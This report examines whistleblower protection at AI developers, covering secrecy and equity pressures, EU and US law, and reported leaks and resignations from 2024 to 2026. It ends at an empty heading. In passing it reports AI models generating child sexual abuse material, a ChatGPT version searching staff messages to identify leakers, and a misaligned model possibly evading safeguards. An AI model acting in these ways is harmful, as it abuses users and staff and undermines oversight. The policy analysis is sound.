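# Whistleblower Protection at AI Developers and the Deterrent Effect of Legal Penalties

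## Whistleblowers, secrecy duties and AI developers: the basic terms

A whistleblower is a person who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger they learned of through work to someone who may act on it. Whistleblower protection is the body of law that forbids employers from punishing people for such reports. It matters at companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) because their staff often find out about a safety failure or a breach of law before any regulator can. It also matters because these staff have a duty of secrecy to their employer and often hold much of their wealth in its shares.

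An insider is anyone who learns of a developer's conduct through work, including former staff, contractors and job applicants. Most insiders never become whistleblowers. A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models.

The main protection in Europe is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), the Whistleblower Directive, which covers people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas. Article 87 of the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on AI) applies the Directive to breaches of the Act. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the Act against providers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots. An EU regulation applies directly as law in every member state, whereas a directive sets a result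 that each state must achieve through its own legislation (transposition). Insiders in different member states may therefore have somewhat different rights under the same directive.

American law counts for at least as much in practice, since most staff of the leading developers work in the United States. California alone is home to about two-thirds of the 50 top AI companies, by the count in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

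### What insiders know

Developers test their models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and then decide how much of the results to publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 index that scored 14 large developers on openness. They averaged 47 per cent for information about risks and 31 per cent for information about measures against those risks. New laws have since required more disclosure, but mostly in the developer's own words. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the California and New York statutes require summaries of risk but not the underlying test data, and give the state no independent way to verify the summaries.

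Security is even harder to judge from outside. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. Bommasani and colleagues list several precautions, including access controls and systems for detecting theft by staff, and report that outsiders cannot tell whether the leading developers take them.

AI developers also have models that the public has not seen. Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that made it. Kwon and Casper describe how such models often run with fewer safeguards than released ones, with some versions complying with any request. They also describe how these models can often do things that no customer's chatbot can, such as change the company's code or start a training run. Internal models produce none of the user complaints, press coverage or academic tests that provide evidence about released models.

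Internal deployment is common. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has acknowledged its staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of development. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as apparent further cases. The practice may become more common. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves.

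Insiders can also see whether a company keeps its own rules. Frontier developers publish safety policies that set out, for instance, which tests must come before a release. Kwon and Casper say that governments and the public cannot reliably determine whether companies follow these policies. Outsiders are sometimes allowed to test a company's safeguards, so Transformer's description of whistleblowers as "likely the only way" to find out whether companies apply voluntary standards is a little too strong. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities. But such visits are temporary and need the company's cooperation, whereas nuclear plants have government inspectors on site.

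### Duties of secrecy and the reasons for them

Staff at AI developers usually work under a non-disclosure agreement, a contract not to reveal certain information. Trade secret law adds a second duty. Under Article 2 of the European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), information is a trade secret if people in the relevant field do not generally know it or have ready access to it, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Anyone who reveals a trade secret in breach of a confidentiality agreement acts unlawfully. A court can order that person to stop and, if they knew or ought to have known the disclosure was unlawful, to pay damages.

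A non-disparagement agreement is a contract not to criticise the company. It can cover opinions, as well as facts the press has already reported. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) makes this point about the exit terms that OpenAI presented to departing staff until 2024. Someone can breach such an agreement without revealing any secret, so the usual arguments for confidentiality do little to justify it.

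Those arguments are serious where real secrets are concerned. A company that spends heavily on research recovers the money partly by staying ahead, and a leak can end that lead overnight. For example, Charnock and colleagues say that figures on how a developer divides its computing power could alert competitors to a new model long before its release. Details of safeguards could help an attacker, or even a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer did not intend), get round them. Bullock and Arnold, who favour stronger protection, accept that too broad a law might let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors without punishment. Transformer reports that executives also worry their companies will become unmanageable if any internal dispute can end with documents in the press.

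How far these interests conflict with whistleblowing depends on what the insider reveals and to whom. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* that a training technique may be a trade secret while the finding that a model poses a substantial risk may not be. They are advocating new legislation, but the distinction is sound because a regulator can often act on the finding without knowing the technique.

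EU and US law both protect some disclosures of trade secrets that are evidence of wrongdoing, but they differ on who may receive them. Article 5 of the EU Trade Secrets Directive requires courts to dismiss a claim against someone who revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. It does not specify who must receive the disclosure. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects disclosure to a lawyer, to a government official or in a court filing under seal, but not to the press. The case for enforcing secrecy is therefore much stronger against publication than against a confidential report to an authority, provided that the authority can keep the information safe.

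### Shares and visas

Frontier developers pay their staff partly in shares or rights to shares, which employees earn gradually in a process called vesting. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation* describes a schedule common among technology companies, in which employees earn nothing for the first year, a quarter of the award at twelve months, and the rest over the next three years. On an award of 20,000 shares, an employee who leaves after eleven months gets none and one who leaves after twelve gets 5,000. An employee who is dismissed normally keeps the vested shares but loses the unvested ones.

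Even vested shares may be hard to sell. OpenAI has no stock market listing, so staff depend largely on sales that the company arranges. The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* describes one in October 2025, in which more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares. Sellers had to have held their shares for at least two years, and about 75 people reached the cap of $30 million. In August 2026 OpenAI bought back roughly another $7 billion of shares, according to *OpenAI-Aktie*, a report on the German finance site finanzen.net. An insider waiting for the next sale has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

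Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Its roughly 5,300 employees then held a reported $232 billion between them (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*), or about $44 million each on average. Holdings varied widely, but estimates in Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* put 96 per cent of staff above $1 million. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, employees can sell 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day and another 35 per cent after the first quarterly results. After that, they can sell only through plans that fix the price and date of each sale well in advance.

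Until they sell, their wealth rises and falls with the company's reputation. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $88.30 on 20 November, a fall of about a fifth for reasons unrelated to whistleblowing. A damaging disclosure could cause a similar fall, and the whistleblower would bear the loss along with every colleague. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) treats a rising company valuation as a collective reward that can lead staff to censor themselves. A ban on retaliation offers no remedy for such a loss, because the loss does not result from retaliation.

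Some insiders' right to live in the United States also depends on their job. The H-1B visa, the largest American programme for temporary foreign workers, ties its holder to a sponsoring employer. The Santa Clara's *The Impact of 60 Days* explains that holders who lose their jobs have 60 days to find another sponsor, change their immigration status or leave. Their position can be precarious even without a dispute at work. In December 2025, law firms acting for Google and Apple advised employees on visas not to travel abroad because they might face long delays in returning, according to OPB's *Apple, Google tell workers on visas to avoid leaving the U.S* (2025). An H-1B holder who is dismissed may have to move a family abroad within two months, while a citizen with savings can stay and look for another job.

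### What whistleblower law does

Much American employment is "at will", meaning the employer can end it at any time and for almost any reason. Whistleblower law makes an exception when an insider's speech meets certain conditions. The employer then may not punish the insider for it, or must remedy the harm afterwards. Lawyers call this punishment retaliation, a term that covers any harm at work that results from a report, from dismissal to a lawsuit.

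Legal protection depends partly on whether an insider tells the employer (an internal report), a competent authority (an external report), or the press or the public (a public disclosure). Statutes generally protect the first two most readily. A person who goes straight to a newspaper may lose protection they would have had if they had reported the same facts to a regulator.

The Directive also requires the reporter to have had reasonable grounds, given the information available at the time, to believe the matter was true. Reporters who make honest mistakes are still protected, but those who deliberately report falsehoods are not. Their motives are irrelevant. This condition is the law's main safeguard for employers who fear false accusations, but it is only a partial one, because a company must still investigate a mistaken but reasonable report and its reputation may suffer if the report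 becomes public.

The timing of the remedy also matters. A law can remove a penalty in advance, for example by making a contract term unenforceable, so that the insider knows before speaking that the term has no force. More often, it reverses a penalty afterward, through a complaint or lawsuit that can take years. Wilson and colleagues describe the case of John Barnett, who reported safety problems at the aircraft maker Boeing. The federal agency that handles aviation retaliation complaints investigated for nearly four years, and three more years passed before Barnett gave sworn testimony.

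The United States has no single whistleblower statute. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts more than fifty federal laws with whistleblower provisions, some of which offer only a right to sue while others add a reward. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2012, according to Bullock and Arnold. An AI engineer can benefit from the SEC's rewards only if the concern can be presented as a financial one.

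### Illegal conduct and dangerous conduct

Laws differ sharply over which insider reports they protect. Many protect only reports that someone has broken the law. California's general whistleblower statute takes this approach, as does the Directive for the most part, which covers breaches of EU law. New York's statute also protects reports of a serious and specific risk to public health or safety, even if the conduct behind it is legal.

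Bullock and Arnold use a hypothetical case to show why the difference matters. A company trains a model that beats its competitors. A routine safety test then reveals that, with a little manipulation, the model will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to release, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to defeat, and publicly misdescribes the test results. An employee reports this in confidence to a government agency and loses their job. After a disaster, a prosecutor might find that the company had broken a law, but Bullock and Arnold thought it doubtful that the employee would have any remedy under the law as it stood in mid-2025. Showing that the company broke its own safety policy would not prove that it broke the law either because, as Bommasani and colleagues note, a developer can release a model against its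 own protocol without violating any statute.

Insiders have tried to close the gap by arguing that dangerous conduct is also illegal. In a July 2024 complaint to the SEC, OpenAI employees argued that the company's failure to keep its public safety commitments had misled investors and so amounted to securities fraud. Wilson and colleagues point out that, under this argument, staff at a developer that made no safety promises would have nothing to report.

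Once a new statute requires a developer to assess a certain risk, failing to do so is illegal, and even a whistleblower law limited to illegal conduct covers a report of the failure. But legislators write duties for risks they already know about, and the staff of a frontier developer may be the first people to encounter a new one. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter by current and former employees in June 2024, made the same point about risks "not yet regulated".

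Protecting reports of danger burdens employers because danger is a matter of judgment on which a company's own experts may disagree, whereas the company can check an allegation of illegality against the law. The usual compromise is to set a threshold. US law already protects federal employees who report "substantial and specific" danger, and Bullock and Arnold support the same wording for AI companies, with protection limited to reports made internally or to officials. They concede that this wording would probably exclude fears of highly speculative harm. That is a real drawback for AI, where much of the worry concerns systems that do not exist yet.

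### The chilling effect and its sources

A chilling effect occurs when people withhold lawful speech for fear of a penalty, whether or not anyone would in fact impose it. An example is an engineer who doesn't make a legally protected report for fear of a lawsuit. If the same fear stops an engineer from selling model weights to a competitor, that is not a chilling effect, because the law is meant to prevent such sales.

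Insiders may fear several consequences. Dismissal is the quickest, since the employer needs nobody's permission and the insider has to go to court to undo it. An insider may also lose equity, either automatically, as when unvested shares lapse on dismissal, or because the company decides to cancel shares or bar the insider from a sale. A company needs a judge to win a civil suit, but the insider has to spend time and money on a defence from the first day. A contractual penalty is a payment or forfeiture that the insider agreed to in advance, often so that the company need not prove its losses from a disclosure. The state imposes criminal fines, and even a small one can come with a conviction.

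No single rule covers all of these. A right to reinstatement does little for a former employee facing a claim for damages, and a law that voids a secrecy clause will not restore a lapsed visa.

There is little direct evidence of what AI staff fear. Wilson and colleagues quote a few remarks from an anonymous survey by OAISIS/Third Opinion, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. These remarks cannot show how common the views are. One employee expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels, the sort of retaliation that is hardest to prove. Another knew of no government channel and believed that using one would have breached the confidentiality agreements they had signed. American trade secret law already protects confidential reports of suspected lawbreaking to officials, so that employee may have feared a penalty that no court would have imposed.

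## What insiders have told the public about AI development, 2024 to 2026

Some insiders speak despite such fears, usually to a journalist and usually anonymously. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that advises insiders and connects them with lawyers, has collected many of their disclosures. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* draws on 30 selected cases from March 2025 to February 2026 and summarises the 16 that AIWI classes as AI safety cases. Seven of these concern OpenAI, six xAI (Elon Musk's AI company), two Meta and one Anthropic.

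AIWI worked from press reports and other public material. It began with more than 70 cases, named and anonymous, and focused on those about AI safety or the frontier developers. It does not explain how it picked the 30, and it did not ask the companies for their side. It also interprets "safety disclosure" broadly. One of the 16 is about slow progress on Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. In three others, most of the sources did not work at an AI developer. They were federal employees, a former Pentagon contracting official, and the heads of nonprofits that OpenAI had subpoenaed. In the remaining dozen or so cases, people at a developer told the press something about that developer.

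### What the anonymous sources revealed

The best-documented disclosure came from an anonymous employee of Meta. In August 2025 Reuters reported on a 200-page internal document of rules for the company's chatbots. The rules allowed chatbots to talk to children in romantic or sensual terms and, with a disclaimer, to give false medical information. Meta confirmed that the document was real and revised it. Forty-four state attorneys general then wrote to AI companies, and a Senate investigation followed. An outside tester could have caught a Meta chatbot flirting with a child, but only the document showed that Meta's lawyers, engineers and chief ethicist had approved rules allowing it.

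Citing eight people familiar with the testing, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its flagship models from months to days. Some of them recalled that when testers had six months, they found certain dangerous abilities only after two months. They also said that OpenAI tested earlier versions of a model rather than the version it released. According to AIWI, the evaluator METR, which had tested models for OpenAI, corroborated the account. The number of sources and the outside confirmation make this one of the stronger cases in the collection.

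More than half a dozen former employees of xAI and its sister company X gave internal documents to the Washington Post for an article in February 2026. They said safety staff had repeatedly warned managers that the companies' AI tools could help users make sexual images of children. They also said xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. French police raided the company's offices within days. AIWI lists the raid among the consequences of anonymous disclosure, but police had probably begun preparing it before the article appeared.

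That month, a single source also told The Information that OpenAI's security team had given a special version of ChatGPT access to the company's internal messages, email and documents. The team reportedly fed it news articles based on leaks, and the model searched for employees who had had access to the same information. One anonymous source is thin evidence. A company has good reason to look for people who leak its trade secrets, but the same tool would also find someone who had told a reporter about a skipped safety test. The risk to such employees is real, since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 over their handling of sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

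### Insiders who gave their names

AIWI has also published case studies of six named people. The cases date back to 2018, and half concern cars, internet search or social media.

Lukasz Krupski, a service engineer for Tesla in Norway, fared worst. He was sanctioned at work for complaining internally about fire risks, according to AIWI's *Lukasz Krupski*. He went to two American regulators in November 2021, and Tesla dismissed him the next month. He then gave the German newspaper Handelsblatt internal files, including about 2,400 customer complaints of unexpected acceleration and 1,500 of unexpected braking. Tesla took him to court, and in June 2023 police searched his home and seized his devices.

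In 2024 a Norwegian court recognised Krupski as a whistleblower and lifted an order that had stopped him from sharing the files. It later ruled that Tesla had treated him unlawfully. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Lukasz Krupski wins retaliation case against Tesla* puts his damages at 150,000 kroner (about £10,000), less than his lawyers had requested. He is out of work and asks the public for donations to cover his living and legal costs.

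Shane Jones still works at Microsoft. He found that its image generator, Copilot Designer, could produce violent and sexual pictures. Microsoft advised him to tell OpenAI, which had made the underlying model, and he did. When he also posted an open letter on LinkedIn, Microsoft's lawyers demanded that he delete it, according to a letter he later sent to the board, quoted in Fortune (2024). He deleted the post but took his concerns to a Senate committee and to the attorney general of Washington state. Microsoft has since updated some of the product's safety features.

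The other four left their employers and went on to lead their own organisations. Timnit Gebru co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, and Google's senior managers wanted her to retract it or remove Google employees' names from it. AIWI says Google pushed her out, though MIT Technology Review (2020) reported at the time that the sequence of events was unclear. She founded a research institute, DAIR, with more than $3.7 million in funding, according to AIWI's *Timnit Gebru*. Frances Haugen gave Facebook's internal research to Congress, the SEC and the Wall Street Journal. She was campaigning through her nonprofit, Beyond the Screen, at the time of MLex's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen on the fallout from her decision* (2024). Jack Poulson resigned over Google's plan for a censored search engine in China and became head of the nonprofit Tech Inquiry, according to The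 Tech Worker Handbook's *Acknowledgments*. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million of equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, and now runs the AI Futures Project.

AIWI reports that all six cases led to some change at the company, but it counts public or regulatory scrutiny as a change, and anyone well known enough for a case study has prompted some scrutiny. AIWI is also inconsistent about Kokotajlo's effect on SB 53, California's law on frontier developers. It says in its overview that his case significantly influenced the law, but in its newsletter that the direct link is unknown. The careers of the six are also a poor guide to what usually happens to people who speak up, because someone who changed nothing and left the industry would be unlikely to make the list.

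### Thirty whistleblowers from other industries

Beri and Baker (2026) studied a more systematic sample from outside AI in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, which covers 30 whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They drew the names at random from two public lists, one by the Government Accountability Project (an American group that works with whistleblowers) and one on Wikipedia. They spent about 90 minutes to three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work. They marked points they could not settle as unclear, so many of their results are ranges in which the low figure includes only the confirmed cases and the high figure adds all the unclear ones.

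Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Harassment was the most common form (27 to 37 per cent), followed by unjust dismissal (20 to 30 per cent). Four people received death threats. Speaking up damaged the careers of 43 to 57 per cent and helped those of 17 to 30 per cent. Half first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83 per cent eventually went outside it.

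Fear of retaliation was a deterrent for at least 43 per cent, and for as many as 83 per cent if all the unclear cases are counted. Doubt that anyone would act on a report was almost as common, at 40 to 83 per cent. If AI staff are similar, a law that protects them from their employer will do little for those who expect the regulator to ignore them.

Everyone in the sample spoke out, including the 43 per cent who felt this fear, so the figures cannot show how many others it kept silent. To measure that, a researcher would need to find people who saw wrongdoing and said nothing, and they rarely come to public attention. Beri and Baker gathered some information on colleagues who had stayed quiet, but it was too sparse and imprecise to publish.

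The two lists also favour famous cases. Beri and Baker think this partly explains why only four of the 30 sought anonymity. It may also inflate the rate of retaliation, because dismissals and death threats attract more news coverage. With only 30 cases, chance alone could move a share of 60 per cent by about 18 percentage points in either direction.

Money seems to have motivated eight of the 30 whistleblowers (27 per cent), while at least 87 per cent had moral reasons. Only four used a legal process that could have paid them, so the low figure for money is not evidence that rewards are ineffective. Beri and Baker recommend rewards for AI whistleblowers, partly because experiments have found that payment makes people more likely to report. They add that AI insiders may be giving up unusually lucrative careers in a small industry where people know one another. Their data cannot be used to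 test this because all the cases date from 2020 or earlier.

### The resignations of 2026

Several researchers resigned from frontier developers in 2026 and gave their reasons in public. In February, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and published a guest essay in the New York Times objecting to advertising in ChatGPT. Users had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and careers, and she argued that an advertising business based on this information would give OpenAI a reason to manipulate them. The press had already reported the advertising plans. Hitzig also wrote that the company's principles "may already be" eroding, but the passages quoted by Scripps News include no example.

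Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned around the same time and posted a letter on X. Sharma wrote that the world was in peril and suggested that the company found it hard to let its values govern its actions. Scripps News mentions no specific decision behind the complaint.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September drew far more attention. Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first stage of training a model, for three years, mostly at OpenAI and for about four months at most at Anthropic. He raised his concerns with his managers before he left, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*. His thread on X, which Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reproduces at length, contained one important factual claim. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the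 end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers express this fear in private while sounding calmer in public.

Some of his colleagues confirmed part of this. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that staff there really do believe AI could kill all humans, and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade. He added that the risk from present models was low, as Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reports. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, made a similar statement about AI developers in general, according to International Business Times Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. These replies are good evidence of opinion among Anthropic's safety staff, but weaker evidence of what OpenAI's executives say in private.

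The rest of the thread was judgment and prediction, including Coxon's statement that neither company was acting responsibly. His testimony to the New York City Council on 5 October was similar. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* says the council's speaker, Julie Menin, invited him, and that Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified remotely. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that Coxon told the council he thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control to AI". Both articles describe his warnings and policy advice, and neither mentions a new incident or document.

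Coxon says he is not a whistleblower because he revealed no company secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. He arguably is one under a definition that includes danger as well as wrongdoing. But he warned about future systems and a whole industry, and gave regulators no specific breach to investigate. Within days of his warning, the heads of rival companies agreed that development should slow down, and senators as politically far apart as Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders voiced alarm. None of the anonymous leaks had as large an effect, although several contained far more new information.

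### Company reports, evaluators and incident reports

The public also learns about AI development from companies' own safety reports. These usually contain more technical detail than a leak, and a company can be held to what it has written. Hubinger, for example, cited Anthropic's latest risk report for the view that present models pose little risk. But the company chooses what to include. In December 2025 four people told WIRED that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the economic harm AI might do, which readers could not have known from the published research alone. At least two researchers had quit, and one of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote on leaving that the team was under pressure to act as an advocate for the company.

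Outside evaluators are more independent than insiders, and they can publish their names and methods with their results. A good evaluation is better evidence of what a model can do than an anonymous employee's impressions. But evaluators need the company's cooperation, and they seldom see how many people work on safety or what managers did with a warning. They are most useful in combination with insiders, as when METR backed up the account that OpenAI had shortened its tests.

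Mandatory incident reports depend less on the company's goodwill, but the company still has to file them. US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they know of to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September 2025 more than 30 current and former xAI workers told Business Insider that they had seen user requests for such material while reviewing conversations with the chatbot Grok, and that Grok had sometimes produced it. xAI had filed no reports with the centre in 2024, when other companies filed 67,000 related to AI.

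A total of zero can mean that no incidents happened or that the company failed to report them. The workers' accounts make the second explanation more likely, although AIWI does not say whether the incidents they described happened in 2024. An authority that receives incident reports needs a way to learn about unreported incidents, and insiders are the people most likely to know about them.

Legislators can also question companies directly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to appear at the New York hearing after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. When Menin asked the executives to give a number for the worst-case risk, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said that she did not know and that no such level of risk was acceptable. A hearing can put a company's position on record, but legislators need to know what to ask, and former staff can help them.

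### Partial, mistaken and self-interested accounts

Even genuine leaks can mislead. In 2026 a federal AI bill that Anthropic had drafted and circulated privately became public, and Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, criticised it at length. The draft would have stopped states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. This was important news about a company that publicly supports regulation, and Anthropic responded that it would rewrite the section on state powers. But the draft was unfinished. It listed the power to halt a dangerous model among those states would lose, but that clause was not connected to the part of the bill that would have removed the power, so Wiblin had to guess what Anthropic intended.

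Insiders may also misunderstand what they see. An xAI worker who reviews conversations knows what users asked for, but may not know what the company's lawyers did about it. The company may be unable to correct the mistake without revealing trade secrets or details about its staff. A document, or several sources in different jobs, should therefore count for much more than one person's recollection.

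Some sources have something to gain. In January 2026 Reuters reported that the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, in a dispute over a $200 million contract. The six sources included senior Pentagon and administration officials. People who brief reporters during a negotiation may be trying to influence the outcome. Coxon's critics suspect that his resignation was part of a coordinated campaign for rules that would favour the biggest companies. He says he decided to leave on his own and only then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice. Some of those people later promoted his statements.

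Personal grievances are common too. Beri and Baker found signs of a grudge in at least a third of their cases. A grudge is a good reason to look for corroboration, especially when the public has only the source's word. It matters much less when people can verify the evidence without trusting the source. Meta's chatbot rules, for example, would still have been authentic if the employee who leaked them had hated the company.

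## The EU Whistleblower Directive: who is protected, for what and how

Protection under the Directive depends on the subject of the report, whether the insider had good reason to believe it, and who received it, so a whistleblower who acts out of a grudge can still be protected. The Directive sets a minimum that each member state had to write into its own law by 17 December 2021, and states may offer more protection. An employee of a private company relies on the national law in court, so gaps in that law matter as much as the wording of the Directive.

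The Directive's binding rules are in its 29 articles. The 110 recitals that precede them are numbered explanations that help judges interpret the articles but create no rights themselves.

### Which breaches count

The Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in the areas listed in Article 2. The areas most likely to matter at an AI developer are product safety, consumer protection, and privacy and network security. An annex names the laws in each area, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends the protection to people who report breaches of that Act.

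Article 5 defines breaches to include acts that respect the letter of a rule but defeat its purpose, such as splitting one product into two so that each stays below a legal threshold. The information an insider can report also covers reasonable suspicions, breaches that are very likely to occur, and attempts to hide breaches. An engineer who learns that a product will go on sale without a compulsory safety check can therefore report the plan. The recitals exclude "unsubstantiated rumours and hearsay" and information that is already fully public.

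Some recent disclosures would have been hard to fit within these limits. When OpenAI shortened its safety tests, for example, no EU law specified how long a developer must test a model. Meta's rules allowing chatbots to flirt with children are a better fit, because the Directive covers consumer protection, but an insider would still have needed reasonable grounds to think the rules broke EU law.

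Article 3 leaves national security to the member states and keeps in place the rules on classified information and on confidential communication between lawyers and clients. The Directive therefore offers little help to an engineer who works on a classified military system or a company lawyer who learns of a breach while giving legal advice. Some states have widened these exceptions. The European Commission's *Implementation and application of Directive 2019/1937* (2024), a review of the national laws, found faults on this point in about half the member states. Some exclude all information related to national security, even when it concerns an area the Directive lists, and a few exclude whole groups of people, such as intelligence staff.

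The exceptions in Article 3 do not include commercial secrecy, so a company cannot put a report outside the Directive's scope just by marking a document confidential.

### Who can claim protection

Article 4 covers people who learn of a breach through their work. They include employees, freelancers, shareholders, board members, trainees, volunteers and the staff of contractors and suppliers. Former staff and job applicants qualify too, and nationality is irrelevant. A person in Warsaw who labels training data for an outsourcing firm can therefore report the developer that ordered the data.

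A customer who discovers the same fault gets no protection, because the developer has no power over the customer's working life. For the same reason, an outside tester whom the developer has hired is protected as a self-employed worker, but a hobbyist who probes the model at home is not.

The ban on retaliation also protects colleagues and relatives who could suffer at work because of the report, and "facilitators", individuals who help the whistleblower in a work-related context. A support group such as AIWI does not obviously meet that definition. France's 2022 law, reproduced in Dalloz Actualité's *Loi n° 2022-401 du 21 mars 2022* (2022), also counts non-profit organisations as facilitators. The European Commission found that several other states had left out groups the Directive covers, such as trainees, volunteers, contractors or suppliers. Leaving out contractors would matter a good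 deal in AI, because developers hire outside firms to label data and review conversations.

Article 6 requires whistleblowers to have had reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true and that it fell within the Directive's scope. A reasonable mistake about either the facts or the law therefore does not remove protection. This particularly helps insiders at AI developers, because even lawyers may disagree about whether a new practice breaks EU law.

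Member states can decide whether companies and authorities must act on anonymous reports. Whatever they decide, a person who reports anonymously and is later identified has the same protection as someone who gave their name.

### Inside the company or straight to an authority

Every private company with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel. Under Article 9, the company must acknowledge a report within seven days. An impartial person or department must then look into it and, within three months of the acknowledgement, tell the whistleblower what the company has done or plans to do, and why. The channel must be open to the company's own workers, but the company may choose whether to open it to contractors and former staff. Those without access to the channel can still report to an authority.

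The threshold of 50 workers applies to each legal entity. A few member states have let corporate groups run one channel for all their companies, which the European Commission considers a breach of the Directive. On the Commission's view, an American developer with a subsidiary of 300 people in Dublin would need a channel there as well as any hotline at headquarters. The developer could pay an outside firm to run the Dublin channel. Companies with 50 to 249 workers may share the staff who receive and investigate reports.

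Article 10 allows an insider to go directly to an authority without using the internal channel first. Article 7 requires states to encourage internal reports, but only where the company can deal with the problem and the insider sees no risk of retaliation. Employers have good reasons to want internal reports, since a manager can sometimes fix a fault in days and the company's secrets stay inside the company. Despite Article 10, several states have made an internal report compulsory or allow a direct external report only in certain circumstances. The European Commission treats both rules as errors. In such a state, an insider who relied on the Directive without checking the national law could lose protection.

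Each state designates the authorities that receive external reports. An authority must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and give the whistleblower feedback within three months, or six where it can justify the delay. It must also tell the whistleblower the final outcome of any investigation. If it has no power over the matter, it must pass the report to an authority that does. States may let authorities close a case that is clearly minor or that repeats an earlier report without new information. Article 6 gives people who report to an EU body, such as the AI Office, the same protection as those who report to a national authority.

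Article 16 protects the whistleblower's identity at both stages. Without the whistleblower's explicit consent, only the staff who handle reports may learn the name or any detail that reveals it. The exception is when the law requires disclosure in an investigation or court case, for example so that an accused person can mount a defence, and the whistleblower must normally be warned first. These rules offer less protection to someone in a small team. If only four people saw a test result, a report about it suggests that one of them made it, even if the authority keeps the file confidential.

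The Directive also protects employers. An authority that receives trade secrets may use or reveal them only as far as it needs to follow up the report. Article 22 guarantees the accused company or manager the presumption of innocence, the right to be heard and access to their file. The authority must also keep their identity confidential while it investigates.

### Going public

Article 15 sets much stricter conditions for public disclosure. An insider can qualify for protection by first reporting to an authority, with or without an earlier internal report, and waiting until the deadline has passed without appropriate action. The test of appropriateness is objective, so the whistleblower's disappointment is not enough. According to recital 79, an authority's decision that a breach was clearly minor can be an appropriate response.

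An insider can also go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. The Directive's examples are an emergency and a risk of irreversible damage. A model's release next week might well qualify if the model breaks a compulsory safety rule and could help people attack hospitals' computers, but a fear about systems that do not yet exist almost certainly would not.

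The remaining ground allows an insider to bypass the authority if reporting to it would risk retaliation or has little prospect of success, for instance because the company may destroy evidence or the authority is colluding with the company. An insider who only thinks the regulator is slow or short of experts would have a weaker case, since Article 15 refers to the "particular circumstances" of the breach.

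"Public" also covers more than many insiders may expect. Recital 45 mentions social media, the press, elected officials, trade unions and civil society organisations. A European engineer who wrote to legislators, as Shane Jones of Microsoft did, might therefore have to meet the conditions for a public disclosure. Human rights case law can protect some people who don't meet them, but that protection is far less certain in advance.

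### An engineer in Dublin

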